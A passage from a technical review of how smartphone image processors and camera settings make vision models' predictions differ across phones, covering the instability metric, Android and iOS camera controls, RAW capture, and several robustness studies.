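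On LOD's long exposures, ordinary pictures scored slightly higher than demosaiced RAW data, although a trained module could still improve on the ordinary pictures. This supports the earlier finding from daylight photographs that processing images for human viewers does little harm when the sensor receives enough light.

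## Why app developers treat the processor as a black box

Redesigning, tuning or replacing the ISP requires a camera that the developer controls, or at least one that supplies RAW data. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021) assume the developer has neither. They treat the ISP as a black box because it is "largely outside the control of the developer" and differs between devices. They contrast their work with that of Buckler, Liu, Schwartz and their colleagues, which they describe as attempts to design a new ISP for deep learning.

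Their argument rests on four premises, the last of which they only hint at:

1. The developer can't change the ISP.
2. The developer can't see how it works.
3. The developer can't list in advance all the phones that will run the model.
4. The processing may change after the app's release. (Cidon and colleagues mention constantly changing phone models, but not software updates.)

If all four premises hold, the developer can only adapt the model or how the app uses its predictions. Current Google and Apple documentation supports some of these premises better than others.

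### What an Android app can set

Android apps control the camera through the Camera2 interface, which sorts cameras into levels. At the FULL level, Android's *CameraMetadata* guarantees manual control of exposure time, ISO, white balance, the tone curve and the correction for dark corners (lens shading). A LIMITED camera may offer some of these controls or none, and the most basic cameras only have to support automatic operation.

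Most processing stages have an "off" mode, so an app can turn off denoising and sharpening on phones that allow it. Android's *HAL subsystem* lists three stages that an app can't disable: demosaicing, colour correction and the tone curve. But on a FULL camera, the app can supply its own colour matrix and tone curve. Supplying a curve also disables colour lookup tables and other non-linear colour changes, according to Android. The app can therefore bypass the tables that phone makers tune by hand to give their pictures a particular look.

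Identical settings don't guarantee identical processing. In "fast" mode, a stage does as much as it can without slowing the frame rate, which may mean no processing on one phone and the best available on another. The same white-balance gains also give different colours on sensors with different colour filters.

Even a standard tone curve can vary. Android's documentation gives a 16-point example of the sRGB curve, and the camera draws straight lines between the points. At 1% of full brightness, this version outputs about 11 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the exact formula gives about 25. An app that copies the example will get much darker shadows than one that places more points near black.

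Image processing can change while an app is running. Many phones present several lenses as one camera and switch between them as the user zooms. When the lens switches, the tone curve and white balance may change even if the app has locked the white balance, and the brightness may jump despite manual exposure settings. Some phones also use different ISP settings for preview, photos, video and video calls, so a model that analyses preview frames may receive differently processed images from one that analyses photos of the same scene.

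The first premise is therefore too strong for a FULL camera, although "largely" is still a fair description. Cidon and colleagues didn't test whether using the same curve on every phone and switching off denoising and sharpening would make predictions more consistent. The approach is worth testing because it needs no new training data.

### What an iPhone app can set

iPhone apps use Apple's AVFoundation framework. For finished photos, an app chooses whether to prioritise speed, balance or quality. In Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), camera engineers explain that in photo mode the last two options override the app's exposure time and ISO. The phone usually merges several frames in these modes, including some that it deliberately underexposes, so it has to choose the exposures itself. An app that needs its manual settings to hold must choose speed.

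The phone also decides how to process each shot. An app can request a resolution, but the system considers the light, the scene and the available processing before it picks a method, as Apple's *Implement high resolution photo capture* (2026) describes. Two optional features can add further variation:

- With fast capture prioritisation, the phone switches from quality to balanced when someone takes several photos in quick succession. Two pictures of the same object, taken a second apart, may therefore go through different processing.
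- With deferred processing, the app first receives a lightly processed copy and can get the final photo later. A model that runs on the first copy might make a different prediction from one that runs on the final photo.

A developer who cares more about consistency than speed can leave both features off.

### Where RAW is available

With RAW data, a developer could bypass most of the ISP and process every phone's images with the same software, an approach called common conversion. Cidon and colleagues tried it, but only two of their five phones could take RAW images, and common conversion made predictions only slightly more consistent.

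RAW availability still varies between phones and can depend on the lens. According to Android, RAW is optional even for FULL cameras and guaranteed only at a higher level called LEVEL_3. Among iPhones, the Pro models from the iPhone 12 Pro onwards offer Apple's ProRAW format. Other models, such as the iPhone 11, can take standard RAW photos through third-party apps, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to shoot RAW or Apple ProRAW photos on your iPhone*. The camera app ProCamera offers standard RAW on the wide and telephoto lenses, and ProRAW on those two and the ultra-wide lens.

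The iPhone's standard RAW format, Bayer RAW, still has one colour value per pixel. Apple says its other format, ProRAW, has already been through demosaicing and a merge of several frames, so it includes two of the steps a developer might want to avoid. In *Radiometric interpretation of Apple ProRAW and Bayer RAW access via AVFoundation*, a researcher asks on Apple's developer forum whether ProRAW values stay proportional to exposure time, which anyone combining exposures or modelling noise would need to know.

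Bayer RAW data is sometimes processed too. Recent iPhones have sensors with 2×2 groups of pixels of the same colour, and the phone combines each group into one pixel before an app receives the data. High-resolution sensors on Android phones typically do the same by default. In Android's model of the pipeline, the ISP does nothing to RAW data, but the *Camera2* documentation includes a flag for cameras that have already corrected lens shading. An app can at least check this flag to avoid applying the correction twice.

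The table lists the options roughly from least to most control.

| What the app uses | What it can choose | What the phone decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finished photo, basic LIMITED Android camera | very little for certain | nearly everything |
| Finished iPhone photo, balanced or quality | quality level, requested resolution | exposure, merging of frames |
| Finished iPhone photo, speed | exposure time and ISO as well | denoising, demosaicing, sharpening |
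| Finished photo, FULL Android camera | exposure, white balance, colour matrix, tone curve, lens shading | demosaicing method, order of stages |
| ProRAW | tone and colour after capture | demosaicing, merging of frames |
| Bayer RAW | nearly all later processing | combining of pixels, sometimes lens shading |

### What an app can learn about the processing

The second premise holds for the ISP's algorithms. Android's pipeline model doesn't correspond to any real ISP, and the stages can run in any order. A developer whose app requests denoising can't tell which method the chip uses.

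The settings are easier to find out. A FULL camera reports the exposure and white-balance values its automatic routines chose for each frame, and can also report the lens-shading correction and the tone curve. If the phone brightened different parts of the picture by different amounts, the reported curve is only the closest available approximation. A developer could use these reports to roughly undo some of the processing, or to check whether the model makes more errors with particular settings.

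### New phones and new software

The third premise is the most convincing for a consumer app. Cidon and colleagues point out that there are thousands of phone models and the range keeps changing, so nobody can collect training photos from all of them. A developer can narrow the range by using Google Play to restrict an app to phones with RAW capture or manual camera controls. But this excludes some users, and future phones that meet the requirement may still process images differently. The premise fails for a company that issues one phone model to all its staff.

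There is less evidence for the fourth premise. In iOS 27, Apple extended deferred processing to more of the photos taken in quick succession on the iPhone 16 and 17. An update can therefore change how an existing phone processes photos, although Apple describes the change as a speed improvement and doesn't say whether the final pictures look different.

Apple's RAW converter is a clearer case, because the same RAW file can produce two different pictures on the same phone, depending on the converter's version. PetaPixel reports in *Apple's RAW Processing is Finally Evolving After a Decade* (2026) that the new version 9 improves sharpness, colour and noise reduction. It uses an on-device machine-learning model, according to AppleInsider's *Photographers get a dramatic RAW update with iOS 27*. Apple says version 9 is off by default, so developers can test their models before adopting it. They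 have this choice for RAW conversion, but not for the finished photos that most apps use.

None of this shows that an update has changed a vision model's predictions. A developer could check by photographing the same test scenes before and after each update.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Engineers who tune ISPs also call them black boxes, but they mean only that they don't know how the ISP works. They can still change its settings, which black-box optimisation requires. Cidon and colleagues describe a developer who neither knows how the ISP works nor controls it, and so can optimise only the model.

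Camera2 falls between the two. In principle, a developer could search for the tone curve and sharpening mode that give the best accuracy on one FULL phone. But the search by Mosleh and colleagues depended on replaying the same images with different settings. Android phones that can reprocess a captured image let the app change little more than denoising, sharpening and JPEG settings, so to compare tone curves, the developer would have to photograph every test scene again for each curve. This is feasible in a laboratory with one phone, but not for thousands of phone models.

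### Who can change the camera

Phone makers have much more control than the developers of other apps. They tune the ISP, and Android gives their own camera apps access to custom modes through a system interface. A maker could use this access to offer a mode for machine vision, much like the one Buckler and colleagues propose. But the maker would have to choose the processing without knowing which models other companies' apps will run, and the ordinary mode would still have to produce attractive photographs.

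Carmakers and robot builders choose the camera, so the black-box argument applies to them only if they buy a part they can't adjust. OpenMV describes two common arrangements. In one, the ISP is inside the sensor chip, which outputs a finished colour image. In the other, the main processor receives Bayer data and runs the ISP itself. The second arrangement keeps tuning and joint training possible, so builders should decide whether they want either before ordering the hardware.

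Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, similarly advises engineering teams working on industrial devices to check the camera's stability and colour processing before setting the model's decision thresholds, but presents no new measurements. Muthu also notes that industrial devices often stay in service for years in mixed fleets. A builder who controls the newest camera may therefore still need a model that tolerates the older ones.

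A web service that receives uploads has the least control. It doesn't choose the camera, the settings or when the photo is taken, and it may not know which device took it. Other software may also have changed the file. For example, Apple's photo picker may convert a RAW file when the user withholds captions or location from an app. iOS 27 records the use of the AI tools Clean Up or Reframe in a photo's metadata, but the service can see this only if the metadata survive the upload. The service can't request RAW data for a photo taken last year, so it has to adapt the model.

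### The accuracy that developers give up

Accepting the ISP as it is can lower accuracy a lot, by about 10 points in *POS-ISP*'s tests on dark scenes. Training can't recover detail that the denoiser or JPEG compression has removed. A model could even be perfectly consistent across phones and still be inaccurate, for example by missing the same pedestrian on all of them.

App developers treat the processor as a black box mainly because most of them can't make the changes that would recover the lost accuracy. They would need RAW data from every phone and processing that works on all of them. Tests of UniISP also showed that the gains don't always carry over from one camera to another. A redesign usually aims for high accuracy on one camera, while Cidon and colleagues want the same prediction on every phone. These goals differ because a model can be equally accurate on two phones and still fail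 on different scenes on each.

This reply is much weaker for an app that runs on a few known phones with Bayer RAW, especially if people use it in the dark. Its developer can train a processing module on the RAW data without changing the ISP. The gain is smaller in daylight. Treating the ISP as a black box is probably the sensible default for a consumer app that people mostly use in good light.

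## Measuring how predictions change from phone to phone

A developer who wants the same predictions on every phone has to measure consistency separately from accuracy. Cidon and colleagues introduced a metric for this, which they call instability. It is the share of images that a model classifies correctly through at least one device and wrongly through at least one other:

instability = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷᵢ = y for some device i, and ŷⱼ ≠ y for some device j]

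The sum runs over all N images. The correct label is y, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for the picture from device i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The "devices" can also be different versions of one photo, such as a JPEG and a PNG. An image that the model gets wrong on every device doesn't count as unstable, even if the wrong answers differ, because it is hard to say that one wrong answer is worse than another.

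### Why accuracy hides disagreement

With two devices, A and B, there are only two ways to disagree. Let a be the share of images that the model gets right only on A, and b the share that it gets right only on B. Images that are right on both add equally to both accuracies, so

instability = a + b
accuracy on A − accuracy on B = a − b

If a and b are equal, the accuracy gap is zero however large they are. Anyone who knows the instability and the gap can work out both kinds of disagreement:

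a = (instability + gap)/2
b = (instability − gap)/2

To test image processing, for example, Cidon and colleagues converted the same RAW photos with two programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. The classifier was right on 54.75% of the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% of the Photoshop versions, a gap of 4.79 points, and instability was 14.11%. If both accuracies cover the same images, those images divide as follows:

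| Result | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Right with both converters | 45.30% |
| Right only with ImageMagick | 9.45% |
| Right only with Photoshop | 4.66% |
| Wrong with both converters | 40.59% |

The choice of converter determines whether the answer is right for one image in seven. An estimate based on the accuracies alone would be about one in 21.

The two accuracies only loosely limit instability. It can be as low as the difference between them, here 4.79%, and as high as their sum or 200% minus their sum, whichever is smaller, here 95.29%. If the errors on the two versions were unrelated, instability would be about 50%. The actual figure is much lower because most images are easy or hard for the model regardless of which converter produced them.

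The maximum possible instability falls as a model becomes more accurate. If a model is 95% accurate on each of two phones, its instability can't exceed 10%, so a very accurate model can have low instability without being especially tolerant of different processing. It is best to report accuracy and instability together.

### Why the number of devices matters

Adding a phone can raise instability or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. An image with a right answer from one phone and a wrong answer from another stays unstable whatever the new phone's result, while a stable image can become unstable. An instability figure for five phones therefore isn't comparable with a figure for two.

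Averaging instability over pairs of phones makes figures for different numbers of phones more comparable. If the model classifies an image correctly on k of n phones, it is right on one phone and wrong on the other in k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With five phones, that is 4 or 6 of the 10 pairs for every unstable image. The average instability of a pair is therefore 40% to 60% of the five-phone figure. For example, 15% instability across five phones corresponds to 6% to 9% for an average pair.

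Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) show both effects in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, though they altered existing images instead of changing cameras. They asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, questions about images. Shifting the images turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. These 1,312 changes reduced the number of right answers by only 76. Across all the alterations, which included cropping, rotation and added text, a single alteration changed the model's answer 7.9% of the time on average, but at least one alteration changed the answer for 37.6% of images.

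### Five phones in front of a screen

Cidon and colleagues' main experiment used a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10, an HTC Desire 10 and a Motorola Moto G5. They fixed all five phones to one mount facing a monitor and drew curtains to block outside light. The monitor displayed one picture at a time, and an app on each phone photographed it. This kept the object, the lighting and the position as constant as possible, so that most remaining differences would come from the phones.

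The 1,537 pictures came from Flickr, Amazon and the team's own cameras. They belonged to five ImageNet classes: water bottle, beer bottle, wine bottle, purse and backpack. Cidon and colleagues repeated the sequence at five angles, from left to right, and report 68,125 photos in total. (Five phones and five angles would give only 38,425, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The team used the same MobileNetV2 classifier, trained on ImageNet, throughout. They checked its predictions by hand and accepted more than one label where ImageNet's classes overlap. For example, "red wine" counted as correct for a bottle of red wine.

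Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but the choice of phone still mattered, because instability was 14 to 17%. Instability was about 15% for most classes but higher for some, and it varied somewhat with the angle.

The model was usually unsure about the unstable images. For stable images, a high confidence score was a good sign that the prediction was right. For unstable images, right and wrong predictions had almost the same scores, so a small change in the picture was probably enough to change the prediction. For a noticeable number of images, the model was very confident on one phone and unsure on another. An app that only double-checks low-confidence predictions could miss some of these.

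### Repeated photos from one phone

Some of this disagreement would occur even with a single phone, because sensor noise differs from shot to shot. Cidon and colleagues took two photos of a water bottle about a second apart with the same Galaxy S10, without touching the phone in between. The pictures looked identical, but the model labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

The study also measured instability across repeated photos of the same object with the same phone. The text gives no number for it, describing it only as "much lower" than the instability across different phones. This same-phone instability is the study's noise floor, and the gap between the two is good evidence that the phones themselves add to the disagreement.

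However, this number may include the effect of moving the phone as well as sensor noise. The chart's caption describes repeat photos, but according to the text, the photos were taken from different angles. If they were, the true noise floor is probably lower still. To measure it properly, someone would have to take at least two shots of every object with each phone in the same position, then compare the instability of two shots from one phone with that of two shots from different phones.

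### Testing the causes separately

Cidon and colleagues then tried to isolate individual causes. To test compression and image processing, they made several versions of each RAW photo from the iPhone and the Samsung. All versions of a photo contain the same sensor noise, so these tests don't need a noise floor.

The table includes the average for a pair of versions, calculated with the formula above, because the tests compare different numbers of versions.

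| What differed | Versions | Accuracy | Instability | Average for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 5 | 59–64% | 14–17% | 5.6–10.2% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% | 4.8–6.4% |
| RAW converter, as a stand-in for the ISP | 2 | 49.96–54.75% | 14.11% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not given | 0.64% | 0.4% |

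JPEG quality is the clearest example of a difference that a developer could miss by looking only at accuracy. Lowering the quality from 100 to 50 reduced the average file size from 3.05 to 0.25 MB and raised accuracy by half a point, but 7.6% of the images were classified correctly at one quality setting and incorrectly at another.

The processor test used stored pictures instead of a camera. An app on five other phones ran MobileNetV2 on the same images from Caltech101, an older labelled collection. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones gave identical results. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones matched each other but differed slightly from the other three.

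Cidon and colleagues suspected that the phones were decoding the JPEG files differently. They computed a checksum of each picture after loading, and the Huawei and Xiaomi checksums differed from the rest. When they repeated the test with PNG files, which don't need JPEG decoding, the instability disappeared. The 0.64% therefore came from the JPEG decoding software, not from the processors' arithmetic.

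JPEG decoding can matter more than this. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that changing the decoder after training lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.39 points. Instability is at least as large as the accuracy gap, so the new decoder must have changed the outcome for at least 1.39% of images. Changing how images are resized to the network's input size lowered accuracy by 1.48 points on average and 2.43 at worst. An app developer can avoid both problems by shipping the same decoding and resizing code to every phone.

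Processors could also matter more if phones ran different versions of the model. In the same benchmark, storing MobileNetV2's numbers with 8 bits instead of 32 lowered its accuracy by 0.77 points. Cidon and colleagues' result holds for phones that all do the same calculation.

### How much the image processing explains

Cidon and colleagues conclude that differences in how phones process images can explain most of the instability. Their experiments support the weaker claim that processing alone can produce instability of this size.

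The main weakness of the converter test is that ImageMagick and Photoshop are not phone ISPs. Both start from a file the phone has already saved, and neither reproduces a phone's automatic exposure or burst merging. Their default settings may also differ more than those of two phones. Predictions differed between the converters on 14.11% of images, but between an average pair of complete phones on at most 10.2%, even though the phones also had different sensors and lenses. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different photos, but it suggests that the converter test exaggerates the effect of switching between phone ISPs.

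The four figures are also not shares of a total, because they add up to 32%, about twice the instability between the phones. If the prediction for a borderline image changes with the file format, the JPEG quality and the converter, the image counts in all three tests. *SysNoise* found that a change can also have a larger effect when combined with others. Using 8-bit numbers lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.06 points by itself, but by 1.09 points on top of other changes. The effects of different changes to the input, however, partly overlapped.

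Cidon and colleagues didn't isolate sensors and lenses, and they list cameras and lenses among the sources that future work should examine. In their test, common conversion made predictions only slightly more consistent, which suggests that processing isn't the whole explanation.

Photographing a screen also differs from photographing real objects. Another camera had already processed the pictures on the screen, so the phones processed them a second time. A screen also emits its own light and has a limited range of brightness. The test covered only five of the network's 1,000 classes, and three of those were bottles. The 14 to 17% is therefore better treated as proof that the problem exists than as an estimate for any particular app.

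### Later comparisons between cameras

Few later experiments have used photos of the same real scenes taken with different cameras. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of such photos for *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle with automatic settings, once with a phone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier.

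They used the pairs to test 47 pretrained encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar numbers. Given one photo of a pair, each encoder had to find the other among many candidates. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photo, and one that was otherwise almost perfect fell below 85%. The numbers evidently describe the camera as well as the scene, so a wrong photo from the same type of camera can look like a better match than the correct one.

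The effect was strongest in encoders trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, which many vision-language models build on. It was weaker in self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels. Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is because self-supervised training includes strong random changes to the images. The experiment doesn't show how often a classifier's answer would change. Also, two recent phones probably differ less than a phone and a ten-year-old camera.

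Other studies give accuracy for each phone. Cui and colleagues trained a network to outline objects in RAW data from an iPhone XS Max. It scored 57.55 on data from that phone, 54.21 on data from the iPhone X, which has a very similar camera, and 48.80 on data from a Samsung S9. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) lists the accuracy difference between two phones for 13 kinds of waste. With a ConvNeXt-T network, the difference was zero for 10 of them but 10.3 points for mango peel and 25.3 for potato peel, a variation that an average over all classes would hide.

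These gaps don't measure the instability, and they are a lower limit on it only if both phones photographed the same items. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a study of using phones to measure how cloudy water is, recommends photographing the same physical samples with each device. Measuring instability requires this kind of paired data.

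### One camera with different settings

Researchers have studied the settings of a single camera more than the differences between phones. These studies leave out differences between makers, but they isolate the effect of exposure, which phones set automatically and in different ways.

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 photos of 2,000 ImageNet pictures shown on a screen. They varied the ISO, shutter speed and aperture, took five more shots with automatic exposure, and did all of this with the room lights on and off. They acknowledge that a screen doesn't reflect light as real objects do.

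*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which replaces the screen with objects that emit no light. It has 192,000 photos under six kinds of lighting. The table shows accuracy with automatic exposure.

| Model | Original pictures | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
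| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% |

Large pretrained models lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50, but DINOv2-g, which has 1.1 billion weights, still lost almost 32 points on the second dataset.

On the screen dataset, choosing the best manual setting instead of automatic exposure raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 32.2% to 80.1% and DINOv2-g's from 84.3% to 94.2%. Instability must be at least as large as the gap in accuracy, so the change of exposure affected whether the prediction was correct for at least 47.9% of the photos with ResNet-50 and at least 9.9% with DINOv2-g. ResNet-50's figure is much higher than the instability Cidon and colleagues found between phones, but the settings also differed far more than those of two phones in automatic mode would.

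On photographs of the screen, the 12 models did worse on average with automatic exposure than with a random manual setting (59.8% against 65.6%), but on photographs of objects that emit no light, they did better with it (34.2% against 21.4%). The lighting also differs between the two datasets, so the screen may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that results from screen photographs apply to ordinary scenes.

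Adapting the model after a photo is taken recovers little of the lost accuracy. An overexposed or very dark photo has lost information that no change to the model can restore. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation with CLIP in *Measurement Plasticity*. CLIP scored 87.6% on the original pictures and 48.98% on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure. The best method that adapted the model to each photo raised this to 58.17%. Taking several photos with different settings and using the model's votes on the best ones raised it to 87.85%.

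Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, used real objects and came closer to measuring instability. They photographed 100 scenes of everyday objects such as cups and keyboards with one Canon camera, under bright and dim light. Different combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture can give the same brightness, so the dataset has groups of photos that look nearly the same. A group counts as inconsistent for a model if the standard deviation of the model's results is larger than their mean. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups, and some models were inconsistent on more than 20%.

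This criterion is stricter than it seems. If the results are simply right (1) or wrong (0) and the model is right on a share p of the photos in a group, then

standard deviation / mean = √((1 − p)/p)

which is above 1 only if p is below one half. A group with 90% right answers and 10% wrong ones would not count, although it is unstable by Cidon and colleagues' definition. Instability over the same groups would therefore be at least as high as these figures, and probably higher.

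### Vision-language models

The same experiment covered 13 open vision-language models, and all of them were sensitive to small changes in the camera settings. Their consistency depended heavily on the form of the question. For example, DeepSeek-VL-7B was very consistent when picking the object's class from a list, but inconsistent on 10 to 20% of the groups when counting or answering without a list.

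Tests of the strongest commercial models have used simulated changes rather than photos from different cameras. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the exposure of pictures that accompany science questions and counted how often the final answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
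| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The first two models are almost equally accurate, but one model's predictions changed more than twice as often as the other's. Accuracy evidently does not reflect all the differences between models or between phones.

These rates are not directly comparable with instability. They include switches from one wrong answer to another, which probably inflates the figures most for the two weaker models. Jung and colleagues also built their benchmark by searching for a variant of each picture that changed the answer, averaging almost 13 model calls per search. If the rates in the table come from a similar search, they are higher than the rate for a single random change, for the same reason that instability rises with the number of phones.

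The models also generate several reasoning steps before answering, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. A model may therefore change its answer even when given the same picture twice. Repeating each question with an unchanged picture would provide a noise floor for the model, as repeated photos do for a phone.

Compression can also affect comparisons between models. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compares four JPEG settings on tasks where a marker in the image shows what the question is about. The choice of setting makes a barely visible difference to the image but can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

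## Whether the processor hides or adds differences between cameras

ISPs can make pictures from different phones disagree, but they also remove differences already present in the sensor data. In an invented example, two sensors with different colour filters photograph the same grey card. One reads R 0.20, G 0.40, B 0.25 and the other reads R 0.30, G 0.40, B 0.16. An ISP calibrated to the first sensor multiplies red by 2 and blue by 1.6, one calibrated to the second multiplies them by 1.33 and 2.5, and both pictures show the same grey. If one maker then warms its colours and the other adds contrast, the pictures differ again.

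Published results seem to conflict on which effect is larger. In two studies, changing the camera reduced performance much more for networks that worked on RAW data. In a third, starting from RAW data made predictions slightly more consistent.

### A processor calibrated to each sensor

Hansen and colleagues measured how well an ISP removes sensor differences when personal taste plays no part. They simulated RAW versions of ImageNet for two sensors, the AR0231 from ON Semiconductor and the Sony IMX290, then trained a MobileNet on the first and tested it on the second. With an ISP tuned to each sensor, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points.

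On RAW data, the network's accuracy fell by 21.8 points according to the paper's text, but by 22.2 points according to its table, from 53.9% to 31.7%. The paper puts the ISP's advantage at 17.5 points, which is consistent with the 21.8-point drop. The discrepancy is too large to be a rounding error but too small to affect the conclusion. By either figure, the network lost about 40% of its original accuracy.

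Some of that loss may come from how the images were prepared rather than from the sensors' physics. The RAW images still contained each sensor's black level, because Hansen and colleagues count subtracting it as an ISP stage. They normalised the images' mean and variance but don't say whether they computed these separately for each sensor. If they used the first sensor's values for both, subtracting an offset and dividing by a scale factor specific to each sensor might have recovered part of the lost accuracy.

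The 4.3 points, however, are close to a best case for the ISP. The simulation distorts colours with gains and a matrix measured for each sensor, and the ISP applies the inverse of both. A real ISP has to estimate the colour of the light. The same algorithms also processed both sensors' images, whereas cameras from two companies would differ in their algorithms as well as their calibration.

### Nine phones with their own processors

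*HeteroSwitch* (Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from real phones, where both effects are present. It studies federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without uploading their photos, and proposes a training method for it. The researchers chose three phones each from Samsung, LG and Google, with at least two years between the release dates of one maker's models. Each phone stood on a tripod in a dark room and photographed ImageNet pictures of 12 classes on a monitor. It saved both the RAW data and the finished picture from its default camera app.

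Kim and colleagues trained a network on processed images from one phone and tested it on those from the other eight, and repeated this for every phone. Each network did best on images from the phone it was trained on. Performance fell by an average of 19.4% across the 72 training and test pairs, with drops ranging from 1.0% to 50.7%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | Pixel 5 | 1.0% |
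| LG Velvet | Galaxy S9 | 4.3% |
| Pixel 5 | Pixel 2 | 5.7% |
| Pixel 5 | LG G7 | 20.0% |
| LG G7 | Pixel 5 | 32.7% |
| Galaxy S9 | Galaxy S22 | 50.7% |

These losses are probably relative rather than in percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify. Elsewhere it describes a rise from 61.17% to 64.71% as an improvement of 5.8%, which is relative. If the losses are too, a network that is 64% accurate on its own phone would lose an average of about 12 percentage points on other phones.

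Phones from one maker were no more alike than phones from different makers. Averaging the published results gives a loss of 20.1% between phones of the same brand and 19.2% between brands. Samsung is the main reason, since the two largest losses in the experiment occurred when networks trained on older Galaxy phones were tested on the Galaxy S22. A developer who has tested an app on one Samsung phone therefore can't assume it works equally well on the others.

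The phone used for training also matters. A network trained on the Pixel 2 lost 11.0% on average, while networks trained on the Nexus 5X or the Galaxy S22 lost 24.5%.

Mixing phones in training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. When each phone contributed images roughly in line with its market share, accuracy on the seven less common phones was 3.2% to 16.9% lower than on the Galaxy S9 and S6, which supplied most of the data. The S22 had the lowest accuracy even though it was the third most common phone. When one phone was left out of an even mix, accuracy on that phone fell for the S9 but rose for the S6, the Nexus 5X and the LG G4, all older phones with simpler processing.

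Kim and colleagues repeated the train-on-one, test-on-another experiment with RAW data. Averaged over the training phones, the loss ranged from 31.7% to 56.4% depending on the test phone, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% for finished pictures. So for these phones and this network, the makers' ISPs removed more variation than they added.

The size of this difference is uncertain because the paper doesn't describe how the RAW values were normalised. A 10-bit file has a maximum value of 1,023 and a 12-bit file a maximum of 4,095. Dividing both by 4,095 would make the 10-bit phone's pictures about a quarter as bright as they should be. A network would then lose accuracy because of a difference in file format that has nothing to do with lenses or colour filters.

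### Swapping one stage at a time

To find out which stages matter most, Kim and colleagues processed the RAW data with a six-stage software pipeline. They trained a network on the standard pipeline's output and tested it on output from versions that omitted one stage or replaced its algorithm. Demosaicing can't be omitted, so they tried two alternatives. Omitting white balance lowered accuracy by 56.0%, and omitting the tone transformation by 49.2%. These losses are probably relative as well.

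Leaving out one stage can reduce performance as much as leaving out the whole ISP because the networks in the RAW experiment were trained on RAW data, while this one was trained only on finished pictures. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the processing for a fixed model, though performance dropped much less.

No phone maker leaves out white balance, so the two figures measure the network's sensitivity more than the differences between real ISPs. Kim and colleagues ran a more realistic test when they replaced the grey-world rule with the white-patch rule, which scales the channels so that their brightest values become white. Suppose a scene has channel averages of R 0.20, G 0.30, B 0.15 and maximum values of R 0.80, G 0.90, B 0.75. The grey-world rule gives gains of 1.5 for red and 2.0 for blue, and the white-patch rule gives 1.13 and 1.2. Both are textbook rules,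 but they would produce pictures with clearly different colours.

Kim and colleagues also added an equalisation step to the standard tone curve. They describe the losses from changing the colour and tone algorithms as significant, but give exact numbers only for the omissions. The test therefore shows that makers' choices are most likely to cause trouble at the colour and tone stages, but not how much.

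### Giving two phones the same processor

Converting RAW files from different phones with the same software should keep the benefit of an ISP and remove the differences between the phones' own ISPs. Cidon and colleagues tested this with the iPhone XR and the Galaxy S10. Each phone saved a JPEG and a RAW file of every picture on the monitor, and ImageMagick converted all the RAW files to PNG with the same settings. Instability between the two phones was 11.5% lower with the converted files than with the JPEGs. It fell for all five object classes, and accuracy hardly changed.

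The 11.5% reduction in instability must be relative, because Cidon and colleagues call it slight. If instability started at 15%, for example, it would fall to about 13.3%. The reduction includes the effect of removing JPEG compression, which the experiment didn't separate from the effect of the ISP.

Cidon and colleagues suggest that the phones may already have processed the RAW files to some extent. Differences in noise, lens and exposure settings also survive the conversion. Differences in white balance may survive too. The RAW files were in DNG format, which normally records the phone's estimate of the light's colour, and a converter that uses this estimate carries over one of the phone maker's decisions. The paper doesn't give the ImageMagick settings, so it's unclear whether the conversion did this.

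The small gain is still surprising, since the same study found that converting identical RAW files with two different programs changed the outcome for 14.11% of images. A rough model can reconcile the two results. Let P be the typical difference in the model's scores that comes from processing, and S the typical difference from everything else. If the two are independent, and the share of images that flip is proportional to the size of the combined difference, then

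instability ∝ √(P² + S²)

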